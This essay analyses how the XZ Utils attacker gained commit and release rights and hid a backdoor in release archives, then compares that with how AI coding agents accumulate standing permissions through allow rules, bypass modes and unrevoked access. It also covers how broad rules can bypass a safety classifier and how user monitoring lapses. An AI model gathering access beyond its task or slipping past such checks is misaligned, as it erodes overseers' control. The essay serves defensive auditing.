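# The XZ Utils backdoor as a precedent for AI agents that gain permissions step by step, and the audits that would catch it

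## Contributors, AI agents and the permissions each can hold

The XZ Utils backdoor was malicious code that a contributor using the name Jia Tan put into two releases of a free compression program in February and March 2024. Over the previous two years, the program's maintainer had gradually given Jia Tan more permissions, largely in return for useful work, until Jia Tan could publish new versions alone. AI agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions on a computer, can gain permissions in a similar way. Someone approves a command, connects a mailbox or lends an account, and the agent may well keep that access after the job is done.

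### A compression library and remote login

XZ Utils consists of a few command-line programs and a library, liblzma, that other software loads to compress or unpack data. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions ("distributions") of Linux, relied on it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Administrators log in to Linux servers remotely through OpenSSH, which does not use liblzma directly. But Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services, and the systemd library they add for this purpose happened to depend on liblzma. Freund (2024) explained this connection when he disclosed the problem in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

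According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command, without logging in, on a server with that link. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins had become slow and traced the slowdown to the backdoor while the bad versions were still mostly in pre-release distributions. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reports no known case in which anyone used it.

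### From sending patches to speaking for the project

Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose a change, called a patch. Sending a patch gives the sender no authority over the repository, the shared store of the code and its history. Someone who has that authority must read the patch and merge it. People who send patches, report bugs or answer questions are called contributors.

A committer can change the code directly, without another person merging the change, but how much freedom this gives depends on how the project reviews changes. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Contributor Ladder*, which describes the usual career path in the foundation's many projects, distinguishes projects that review changes before they go in from projects that review them afterwards. Some projects mix the two, so a committer may edit the documentation freely but still need a colleague's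 approval for code. *How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?* (2024) treats promotion to committer as both a sign of trust and a grant of higher privileges. This combination makes commit access awkward to revoke.

Karl Fogel's handbook *Producing Open Source Software* advises against promoting people who behave badly in public forums, however skilled they are. Fogel's concern is mostly social: a project that chooses badly may one day have to revoke someone's access, which is "never pleasant" and can split a community. He worries less about harm to the code because he expects that review would spot it "quickly anyway". That assumption is fair where several people read each other's changes, but much weaker in a project with a single tired volunteer.

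The maintainer ranks above the committer and runs the project, including its releases. Building a release means packaging a snapshot of the code, giving it a version number and signing it cryptographically so that users can check who made it. In Apache projects, a committee fills this role and decides when to start on a release and whom to invite as a committer. A new committee member needs at least three binding votes in favor and no veto, in a vote that stays open for at least 72 hours, and then the foundation's board has another 72 hours to object, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *So you've become a committer on an ASF project. Congratulations! Now what?*.

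Small projects seldom have anything like this. Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* says that they tend to have one or two maintainers and that one person, usually the original author, has the final say. Its advice on when to give out commit access is "do what makes you most comfortable". XZ Utils was such a project, run by Lasse Collin as an unpaid hobby. He granted permissions and was the only established check on how their holder used them.

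Speaking for the project also gives a contributor power, though it involves no code. When distributors decide whether to take a new version, they listen to the person who announces releases, answers bug reports and appears as the contact address. Przymus and Durieux describe Jia Tan as the de facto community manager of XZ Utils by the end, more active in that role than Collin.

The title "maintainer" is a poor guide to what a person can do in a project, so each person's permissions have to be looked up separately. Open Source Guides says that in some projects the maintainers are the only people with commit access, while in others they are the people listed in the introductory file. Collin and Jia Tan were both maintainers of XZ Utils, but they held different permissions. Collin (2024) later stated that Jia Tan had access only to what was on GitHub, which hosted the project's code, including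 one subdomain of the project's website. Only Collin controlled the main site and the project's own code server.

### Why a release can differ from the repository

The release archive, or tarball, is the packaged file that a project publishes and that distributors build from. GitHub automatically generates one for every version as a plain copy of the repository, but many projects written in the C programming language also publish a second. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) describes how a developer makes this second archive by hand, on their own machine, from slightly modified source code. The changes have an innocent purpose, since release tools add build scripts that save the recipient some work. Distributors generally prefer the handmade version. Of roughly 61 Debian packages in the study, all important to internet-facing servers, only 10 relied directly on the automatic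 copy.

The automatic copy carries no developer's signature, so its users must trust the hosting platform. Users of a handmade archive must instead trust whoever made it. The signature shows who built the file, but not whether its contents match the code that other people have read.

In XZ Utils, this gap made the right to publish releases more dangerous than the right to commit. Freund found one part of the backdoor only in the release archives, and Collin confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed both backdoored archives. Collin also noted that the malicious files in the repository were harmless without a trigger that the repository never contained. A reviewer who read all the code in the repository would therefore not have seen everything that distributors were about to build.

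### What an AI agent is

People use the word "agent" loosely. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, which is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is an executable program with a fixed set of inputs, such as one that writes a file, sends an email or runs a command.

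In an example from Pirch and colleagues, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The surrounding program, called the runtime, gives the model the request and a description of each available tool. The model outputs a structured request to call the weather tool. The runtime makes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs a request for the spreadsheet tool, and the cycle continues until the task is complete or the runtime reaches its limit on the number of steps. The model only produces text, and the runtime uses its own permissions to make any changes to the spreadsheet.

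### Where an agent's permissions come from

An agent's connected tools are the most visible source of its permissions. An agent with no email tool cannot send email, unless it has another route, such as a general tool for running commands. The set of tools tends to change after the first approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. The agent can then do more, although nobody installed a new version of it, and the paper recommends a fresh approval at each such change.

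Many agents also ask a person for approval before they act, and the approval prompt often offers more than yes or no. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks to run a project's tests, the user can approve once, refuse, or approve and stop it from asking again about commands of that form. (Some prompts also let the user hand later decisions to an automatic classifier.) The don't-ask-again answer creates an allow rule, a saved setting that lets an agent run every command of a certain kind without asking. For commands, Claude Code writes the rule into a settings file and applies it in future sessions anywhere in the same repository. Permission to edit files, when given at a prompt, lasts only until the session ends.

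In Anthropic's own example, an allow rule for "git log" followed by a wildcard covers only commands that display a project's history, whereas a rule for "git" followed by a wildcard covers everything the version-control program can do. The runtime enforces these rules, while written instructions to the model affect only what the model tries. An auditor can therefore read the rules in a file and need not rely on the model's account of them.

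Other permissions are set in the services the agent contacts. Some services accept an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it. Others issue tokens with a stated scope, such as permission to read files. Surapani and colleagues object that such a scope leaves out nearly everything about the task, including which documents it concerns, who may receive them, and when the work is over. Cloud providers also offer roles, which are bundles of permissions that an organization attaches to a running program so that the agent acts under its own identity.

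Very often, an agent inherits its permissions because it runs with someone else's account, token or role. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes authority that a user delegates from authority that belongs to the agent's own managed identity, and notes that in both cases the agent passes through access controls designed for people and ordinary services. If a developer's account can still reach a customer database because of a project three years ago, an agent running under that account may reach it too, without anyone having to approve it. Agents can also pass permissions to sub-agents that they start to handle part of a job. Unless something limits the permissions passed on, a sub-agent whose only task is to summarize a document may receive the right to change it.

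### Grants, combined access and audits

A grant is a single decision that gives a person or an agent a new power. Giving a contributor commit access is a grant, and so is saving an allow rule. Merging a contributor's patch is not a grant, because it doesn't let the contributor do anything new. A standing grant stays in force after the task it was given for ends.

A small sports club shows how permissions add up. The treasurer lets a volunteer enter bills into the club's accounts. In a busy month the volunteer also gets the right to add new suppliers, because waiting for the treasurer delays everyone. Then the treasurer goes on holiday, lets the volunteer release payments under 500 euros, and forgets to withdraw that permission on returning. Each decision had a good reason, but the volunteer can now invent a supplier, enter its bill and pay it, which nobody at the club decided to allow.

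The volunteer's combined access is what all three rights allow together, as opposed to what each allows alone. Privilege accumulation is the growth of combined access as rights are granted one after another and seldom withdrawn. The club could have prevented the problem with separation of duties, a rule that no person or agent may hold certain powers together. Under this rule, whoever adds suppliers could not also release payments.

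Permissions add up in the same way for AI agents. Surapani and colleagues mention reading a sensitive file and then sending an email. An organization may have good reason to permit each action separately, but together they can send the file's contents outside the organization. Counting an agent's own permissions may not be enough. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot open confidential data but can approve someone else's access to it, and agents whose reach depends on what they can get other agents to do.

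The oldest remedy is least privilege, the principle that a holder should have only the permissions its present task needs. Under this principle, the club would have ended the payment right on the day the treasurer came home. The idea goes back to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), organizations settled for broader job roles because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. The paper argues that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents, because an agent's task arrives as text from which software can work out the permissions needed.

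A permission audit reviews what a holder can do, rather than what it has done. A check of the volunteer's rights finds the problem on the first day, even if the volunteer is honest and the club's payments show nothing wrong. Jia Tan's conduct would have passed most inspections for a long time, since Przymus and Durieux count only eight malicious commits, all from 2024, in more than two years of otherwise ordinary work.

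The history of XZ Utils may not predict how an AI agent's combined access will grow. Jia Tan appears to have wanted the permissions from early on, whereas an agent might collect them without a plan, because the people around it find each approval convenient. The public record of XZ Utils does allow a rough test of which permission audits would catch such growth. Anyone can pick a date before the first bad release, list the permissions Jia Tan held then, and check whether a particular audit would have raised an alarm.

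## How one contributor's access to XZ Utils grew, 2021 to 2024

Jia Tan first wrote to the XZ Utils mailing list on 29 October 2021, offering a small file of formatting settings for text editors. Russ Cox, who reconstructed the case in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, found nothing wrong, even in hindsight, with that patch or those that followed over the next months. Fourteen months after that first message, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and by May 2023 was building the archives that distributors use. The mailing list, the repository's history and Lasse Collin's later statements give dates for almost every step, but some gaps remain because Collin and Jia Tan discussed much in private.

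### Patches, complaints and Collin's replies

Collin merged the first change from Jia Tan's email address on 7 February 2022. Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first authored commit to 21 January. These may well be the same change, because Git, the program that stores the project's history, records the day an author wrote a change separately from the day someone committed it. By late April, Collin had merged four of Jia Tan's patches.

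On 22 April someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained that another of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, apparently one sent three days earlier. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," Kumar wrote. On 19 May a second stranger, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologized the same day for being slow. He wrote that his resources were "too limited", that Jia Tan had been helping him off the list, and that Jia Tan "might have a bigger role in the future".

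The emails got nastier in June. Kumar wrote on the 7th that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer" and suggested that Collin no longer cared. Collin answered the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues, among other things, had limited what he could do. He reminded the list that XZ was an unpaid hobby. He now said only "we'll see" about the bigger role for Jia Tan.

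A week later Kumar accused Collin of choking the project and asked why he would wait until version 5.4.0 to change the maintainer. On 21 June Ens said sorry about Collin's mental health issues, then suggested that he hand either the C version or the Java version to someone else. The next day Kumar asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was under way.

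Cox concludes that the pressure worked. It probably helped, but Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, after one complaint and one civil question. He cited the help he was already getting. The harsher emails may have brought the date forward or made it harder for him to continue slowly, but outsiders can't tell how much difference they made. Jia Tan gained the first power that anyone can date four months after Collin's last reply.

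The complaints also came as the project was getting busier. Przymus and Durieux count eight new people on the mailing list between February and December 2022, in addition to 29 earlier ones, and only two of the newcomers pressed Collin. Over the same period, the project had 65 commits thanking someone for help, compared with a median of 16 a year previously. To Collin, Kumar and Ens could have looked like impatient members of a growing group of users.

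### What is known about the people behind the names

Most people who have studied the case think Kumar and Ens were fake identities run by whoever ran the Jia Tan account, but the evidence is circumstantial. According to The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack*, the complainers had no online presence beyond their brief appearances on the XZ list. For those with Proton Mail accounts, the encryption keys dated from the day of their first post or a few days before it. This suggests the accounts were new, but a user can generate a new key for an old account. Cox also cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

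Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024) states that Jia Tan, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens are not real names, and that nobody knows who used them. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the pattern fits coordinated fake accounts but could still be coincidence. Coincidence seems unlikely, because Ens went quiet for nearly two years, then returned to ask again for faster updates around the time the malicious code was added. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between any of these accounts and Jia Tan, so the connection is a good inference but remains unproven.

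Another name, Hans Jansen, is harder to judge. Jansen sent two patches in June 2023, which Collin accepted, and reappeared on 25 March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the second backdoored version. Boehs (2024) notes in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* that Jansen's account on Debian's development site was then less than a week old. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the 2023 patches were a genuine improvement.

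Attempts to locate Jia Tan have mostly relied on the times and time zones stored in commits. Boehs relays one analysis that found the commits matched office hours in a time zone two or three hours ahead of Greenwich, along with a dissenting view. Nossum (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, advised against speculating from time zones before Collin had given his account. Collin then gave ordinary explanations for some of the commit data in his review notes for Tukaani, the umbrella project that includes XZ Utils. For example, he and Jia Tan had sometimes agreed to record a commit under the other's name, and some routine Git operations reset the dates.

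The project's list of authors, in a copy at FreeBSD, now refers to Jia Tan and "the team behind him", but gives no evidence that there was a team. Mastronardi (2026) reports in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that nobody has identified who operated the Jia Tan account.

The record shows that whoever controlled Jia Tan's account and signing key made both bad releases. Freund thought it was the less likely explanation that an intruder had taken over an honest developer's computer, because Jia Tan had been discussing supposed fixes for the errors those releases caused on several mailing lists.

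### The grants in order

The table lists Jia Tan's gains in chronological order. The first two rows are patches rather than grants of access, but Jia Tan's reputation began with them. Most dates come from Cox.

| Date | Power gained | Who gave it | Reason visible at the time | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Oct 2021 | None (first patch) | Nobody | Convenience for developers | Began a record of useful work |
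| 7 Feb 2022 | None (first merged patch) | Collin merged it | A sensible check in the code | Added to that record |
| 28 Oct or 12 Dec 2022 | Membership or ownership of the GitHub organization | Presumably Collin, or Jia Tan by creating it | More visibility for the project, less traffic on Collin's server | Yes, as the base for releases and the website |
| 30 Nov 2022 | A copy of incoming bug reports; the public title of maintainer | Collin | Jia Tan was already helping | No known misuse |
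| By 30 Dec 2022 | Direct commits | Collin | A year of good patches and Collin's lack of time | Yes, to add malicious files in 2024 |
| By 18 Mar 2023 | Signing the label that marks a version | Collin | Jia Tan was already coordinating releases | Yes, for both bad versions |
| 20 Mar 2023 | Contact for Google's fuzzing service | Google's project, with Collin's approval | Jia Tan did most of the maintenance | Unclear |
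| By 4 May 2023 | Building and signing release archives | Collin | Continued release work | Yes, decisive for the backdoor |
| 19 Jan 2024 | The XZ Utils website | Collin presumably redirected the address | Easier editing | No known role in the backdoor |
| 20 Mar 2024 | Place in the Linux kernel's list of maintainers (proposed) | Collin asked for it | A missing entry | No, the kernel developers dropped it |

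The sources disagree about some of these rows. An organization on GitHub is a shared account that holds a group's repositories, and its owners decide who belongs to it. Cox says Jia Tan joined the Tukaani organization on 28 October 2022, and notes that membership alone gives no special access but is required before maintainer access. Przymus and Durieux say Jia Tan created both the organization and the repository on 12 December, and became their owner by doing so. Both accounts can't be right as written, because Jia Tan couldn't have joined the organization six weeks before it was created.

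Przymus and Durieux may have mistaken the date the repository moved for the date the organization was founded. Collin did have strong rights in the organization. He reports on Tukaani's incident page (2024) that within days of regaining his suspended account in April 2024, he overwrote part of the history of a sister project's GitHub repository. It is still unclear from the evidence here whether Jia Tan was an owner and could have shut Collin out.

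On 30 November 2022 Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that forwarded to both him and Jia Tan. According to Przymus and Durieux, on 12 December Jia Tan set a personal address as the default contact in the form that GitHub users fill in to report a problem. The two changes appear to have been made in different places, and the second left Collin out.

Cox dates Jia Tan's first visible use of direct commit access to 30 December 2022, when Jia Tan merged a batch of changes without Collin. Collin may have granted that access earlier. Boehs dates the first merge to 7 January 2023, but Collin's own review of Jia Tan's work covers commits from December 2022 onward, which fits Cox's date better.

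Sources give three different dates for Jia Tan's first release. Przymus and Durieux put it at 13 December 2022. Cox puts it at 18 March 2023, when Jia Tan tagged version 5.4.2, and assumes that Jia Tan also built the archive. A tag is a signed label on the exact code that makes up a version. According to the review notes for Tukaani, Jia Tan signed that tag, but Collin built and signed the archive. The first archives Jia Tan built were for versions 5.2.12 and 5.4.3.

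Collin's version is the most convincing, partly because anyone with the files can check who signed them. It also has some support from a Fedora mailing list post by Björn Persson, who found that the distribution had added Jia Tan's public key on 4 May 2023, with its update to 5.4.3. The December date may refer to posting a release on GitHub or announcing it. So Jia Tan signed a version label for Collin's archive in March and was building archives by early May. These were two separate grants, though most accounts treat them as one.

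Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, feeds open-source programs large amounts of malformed data to find bugs, some of which could be security holes. It reports them to a contact for each project. On 20 March 2023, Jia Tan asked to replace Collin's contact address for XZ Utils, and Collin approved. In July, Jia Tan also changed how the service tested XZ Utils. Cox thinks this may have been groundwork for the attack but may also have been innocent. Neither Cox nor Przymus and Durieux mention Jia Tan suppressing a bug report.

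The project's website moved to GitHub in January 2024 after a user requested it. Przymus and Durieux describe this user's account as the only one active in that period without a credible history. Boehs describes a later request to OSS-Fuzz that changed the project's address there to the new site.

The last row concerns the copy of the XZ decompressor inside the Linux kernel. The kernel has a maintainers file that lists whom to contact about each part. Collin (2024), in *[PATCH 01/11] MAINTAINERS*, explained that he had looked after this code since 2010 but had forgotten to list himself, and that "nowadays Jia Tan is the other maintainer". Being listed would not have let Jia Tan change the kernel directly, but it would have given Jia Tan standing with its developers. The proposed entry also listed the new subdomain for information and GitHub for bug reports, and Jia Tan had access to both.

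The proposal spent a few days in linux-next, the kernel's staging area for upcoming changes. Andrew Morton, a senior kernel developer, removed it after the backdoor became public. Collin (2024), in *[PATCH 00/11] xz*, thanked Morton and said that he himself was on holiday and had only happened to look at his email. When Collin submitted the entry again that summer, in *[PATCH v2 01/16] MAINTAINERS*, he listed only himself.

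### What Jia Tan did for the project

Przymus and Durieux tried to measure the work that earned the contributor this access. They collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events (such as comments, reviews and requests to merge code) and 307 mailing-list messages. A program labeled 91,263 changed lines as code, documentation, tests or translations, and the researchers classified the conversations by hand.

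Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than code. The focus shifted from code in 2022 to general upkeep in 2023, including translations, the build system and automated testing, then back to code in early 2024. Przymus and Durieux argue that documentation and translation build credibility while attracting little scrutiny. That is plausible, but counting changed lines overstates such work, because one edit to a manual can change a dozen translated copies. A few lines of code may have taken longer to write than such an edit and impressed Collin more.

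Their suspicion about the translations seems shakier. They think that Jia Tan replaced the usual process with machine translation or text copied from other projects, mainly because there were so many languages. When Collin compared the project's files with those of the outside group of volunteer translators, he found that the differences had clear reasons, very often adjustments to spacing, and that the project had usually discussed them with the translators. He had agreed to at least one shortcut himself, so that fixing a typo in the English text wouldn't hold up a release. (Collin was looking for sabotage, so he may not have noticed a clumsy sentence in a language he doesn't read.)

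Collin's notes on the code give a sense of what working with Jia Tan was like. Most entries are just "OK". Others record a copying mistake, a memory leak in a test, and a repair that itself needed repairing. Collin writes twice that he gave in after Jia Tan kept pushing for something he didn't care for. In January 2023, Jia Tan could already commit directly but still asked Collin to approve one change, which stayed on a separate branch until he did.

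Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits. Collin's statements support that number, since by his account purging the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping eight commits. Boehs relays a count of 276 commits under Jia Tan's usual email address, so the malicious share was about three percent. Przymus and Durieux acknowledge that the rest looks much like the work of an enthusiastic volunteer. They also warn that they could not see private conversations and that hindsight may have affected how they interpreted Jia Tan's motives.

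### What commit access and release authority each contributed

Jia Tan used commit access in the attack. Cox reports that Jia Tan merged the hidden payload on 23 February 2024 and replaced it on 9 March, and Freund found the same files in the repository. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan's write permission "does not appear" to have played a part in the attack, and that Jia Tan pushed no malicious code to the repository, but this is hard to reconcile with the eight malicious commits they list.

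Their remark holds in a narrower sense. Jia Tan didn't rewrite the project's history, and the payload lay dormant in the repository because Jia Tan added the trigger only to the handmade release archives for versions 5.6.0 (24 February) and 5.6.1 (9 March). Jia Tan hid both parts well enough that neither drew attention when it was added.

Commit access let Jia Tan put the payload in the official code without a second person merging it. Release authority let Jia Tan add the trigger that made the payload a working backdoor, and send both to distributors under a signature they already accepted. If Collin had still built the release archives himself from the repository, as he did for 5.4.2, they would have contained the payload without the trigger.

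If Jia Tan had kept release authority but lost direct commit access, Collin might still have merged the files. In late February, a commit by Jia Tan disabled a security restriction in the xz program (26 February according to Przymus and Durieux, 28 February according to Cox), and the repository lists Collin as the committer. Cox thought Collin had probably missed the flaw, though someone might have forged his name. Collin later found no signs of forgery, so he most likely missed the flaw.

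The sources also date the start of the attack differently. Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January 2024, while Cox dates the payload to 23 February. In Collin's notes, a January change is "the first commit preparing for the backdoor", and the backdoor files follow in February. So the attacker committed the preparation in January and the payload on 23 February.

Collin kept checking releases after handing them over. The first 5.4.4 archive in one format was clearly too big, and he got Jia Tan to redo it. In 5.4.5 he noticed that the file-ownership details were wrong. The obvious explanation was that Jia Tan had run the wrong packaging command, but Jia Tan wouldn't admit that, even though it would have ended the questions. Collin compared the archive with one he had built himself, found no other problems and let the release go ahead. In his notes, he doesn't mention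 making such a comparison for 5.6.0. He also writes that he never reviewed the folder with the project's GitHub settings, including its automated jobs.

### What Collin kept

According to Collin's account on Tukaani's incident page, Jia Tan had access only to what was hosted on GitHub, which included the xz.tukaani.org subdomain only after the website moved there in January 2024. Collin described the same limits in his first statement, from the day after the public disclosure, a copy of which is in Freund's mailing-list thread.

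Persson noticed that older archives on tukaani.org appeared to be signed with the same key as the ones on GitHub, and wondered whether the attacker could upload files to the main site as well. This seemed to contradict Collin's account, but a signature doesn't show who put a file on a server. Collin could have uploaded archives that Jia Tan had built, which would fit both his account and Persson's observation.

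Because he controlled the main domain and managed the records that included the subdomain, he could cut off Jia Tan's website without Jia Tan's cooperation. He could also still publish from his own server while GitHub had the project's repositories closed. Both helped with recovery, but neither limited what Jia Tan could release through GitHub beforehand.

### The discovery

Jia Tan pushed to get the new version into Linux distributions quickly, and began emailing a Fedora developer about it on 27 February. Debian added 5.6.0 to its testing branch on 5 March and updated to 5.6.1 on 27 March, two days after Jansen's request. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

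By then Andres Freund had found the backdoor. He had been measuring small differences in database performance and needed an otherwise idle machine. Boehs reproduces his explanation that login processes were using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the attempts failed immediately because the usernames were wrong. Freund traced the time to liblzma but couldn't identify the function responsible with his tools. He then remembered an odd error in automated tests of the PostgreSQL database a few weeks earlier, after a software update. In a Microsoft podcast (2024), he said he didn't think of a backdoor at first, but "the more time I spent the weirder it got".

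In his public report, Freund showed a failed login taking about 0.8 seconds with the bad library and 0.3 without it. He had first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then found that the problem came from XZ Utils itself. He alerted Debian and a private list of distributors' security teams on 28 March, the same day as Jia Tan's request to Ubuntu, and published his findings the next day. He later said the discovery had "really required a lot of coincidences".

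Debian reverted to an older version on 28 March, and GitHub soon suspended both maintainers' accounts. On 30 March Collin turned off the forwarding from the shared bug-report address to Jia Tan, which he had set up sixteen months earlier. Neither Cox's timeline nor Collin's statements record him withdrawing any of Jia Tan's permissions before the discovery.

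## How an AI agent's permissions grow through routine approvals

An AI agent tends to gain a permission when lacking it holds up someone's work. For example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent tries to run the project's tests, and the runtime pauses for the developer's approval. Sometimes the model itself stops and requests what it needs from the user to continue. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why Claude Code had stopped work on its own. In 12 percent of cases it was requesting missing credentials, tokens or access, and in another 11 percent it was requesting approval or confirmation before acting.

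The developer wants the bug fixed, the agent's request usually makes sense, and approving it takes one keystroke. Often the developer also has to choose how long the approval lasts, and people probably give this less thought.

### From one approval to a saved rule

From the start, Claude Code can run a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder or searching a file, without approval. For most other commands, it prompts the user first, unless the user has chosen a mode that works differently.

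Anthropic's documentation illustrates the prompt with "npm test", the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. The don't-ask-again option is for "npm test *", which covers every command that begins with those two words. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can display everything it would allow, so the user can see the extra breadth. Even so, someone who chooses that option just to run the tests has approved a larger set of commands for every future session in that repository. "npm test" also runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, so if somebody edits the script, the same rule allows the new version to run.

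A user can save several permission rules with one click. Coding agents often chain commands together, and when a user permanently approves a chain, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needs approval, up to five. If one of the commands switches to a folder outside the project, it also saves a rule that allows reading that folder.

In Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, an approval can also cover more than the original request. The user can approve a command once or approve the whole tool for the rest of the session. GitHub gives Node, a program that runs JavaScript, as an example of a tool that triggers this prompt. A user who approves Node for the session after seeing one harmless script has also approved every other script run with it in that session. Permanent tool approvals apply to one repository or folder, but according to GitHub, when a user permanently approves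 one web address, Copilot CLI adds the whole domain to a list that applies in all sessions.

When a user permanently approves a command, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saves it to a rules file that belongs to the user rather than to the project. Codex may also suggest a prefix rule, which covers every command that starts with certain words. OpenAI tells users to review the suggested prefix carefully before accepting it. This is sensible because the agent's software is suggesting how broad the agent's own permission should be.

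### Permissions that outlive the task

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how a permission can outlive its purpose even within a single task. In the paper's example, an agent has to add a time-limit setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests, then needs a second file because the setting has to pass through that one too. Once the tests succeed, the agent no longer has a reason to touch the second file, but an ordinary list of permitted files may leave it open for the rest of the run. Santos-Grueiro calls this lingering authority. A standing grant creates the same problem on a longer scale, because the permission can last for weeks or months after the need ends, or indefinitely.

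Users can't always withdraw a permission, even when they remember giving it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way to revoke access to a folder once they had given it. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when they reopened it. As far as they could tell, the only permanent remedies were the operating system's own settings, where available, or uninstalling the app. (These products change quickly, so Anthropic may have fixed this since.)

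Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 permission systems that researchers and developers had proposed for agents. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others learned from the user's approvals and refusals but offered no way to undo what they had learned. Michael and Roesner object that such systems treat a one-time decision as valid in all future circumstances.

Approvals don't have to accumulate. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, Michael and Roesner had to approve every action that required permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. An approval there can't become a standing permission, but the user has to answer many prompts. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions for the browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode required approval for that.

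### How many users have broad rules

The best public figures on saved rules come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). As of June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, such as one that lets the agent start Python with any input. Python runs whatever code it receives, so such a rule blocks very little. The share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

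If all three percentages refer to the same group of users, almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. Anthropic's wording could also mean 5 and 43 percent of the people with rules, in which case roughly a quarter of active users had written a very broad one. The first reading seems more natural, but very broad rules are common under either.

Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode, which skips all the prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines turning off every prompt with an approval that may be quite narrow. A more informative figure is that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

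These numbers only partly fit the idea that permissions grow in small steps. A user who writes a rule allowing everything Python can do grants nearly every possible permission on that computer at once. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many users set up such rules for convenience while they were approving actions by hand. Their irritation may build up gradually before they write the rule.

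In the newer automatic mode, a classifier (a second model that judges each action) handles most approvals. Claude Code sets aside the broadest rules in this mode, including blanket shell access and wildcard rules for Python and similar programs, because they would let commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for a code-formatting tool, still apply. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several paid plans have started in automatic mode unless the user had chosen another default. The June figures therefore describe how people set up the product under the old default, and Anthropic published them when arguing for the new one.

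Claude Code keeps the broad rules in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An auditor who finds a broad rule there also has to ask which modes the user works in.

### Misplaced trust or a different style of supervision

Anthropic's autonomy study, from February 2026, found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted in about 9 percent.

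Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners who approve every command have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company's internal results are consistent with this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. At least some of the extra trust was deserved, because the agent had become better at the work.

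The study lists other explanations. Claude Code then asked about each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the product to their taste. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The most experienced users may also have been different from the start. The study covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication averaged at least about five a day. People who rely on an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from their first week.

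The most common reason users gave for interrupting Claude, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The next, at 17 percent, was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. Other users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. None of these reasons is clearly about an agent using access it shouldn't have, so the rise in interruptions is decent evidence that people are paying attention to the work but weak evidence that they are watching the permissions.

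In an independent study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 69.2 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, which supports Anthropic's interpretation. But 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 40.2 percent let the agent run with little active monitoring. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. Another described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

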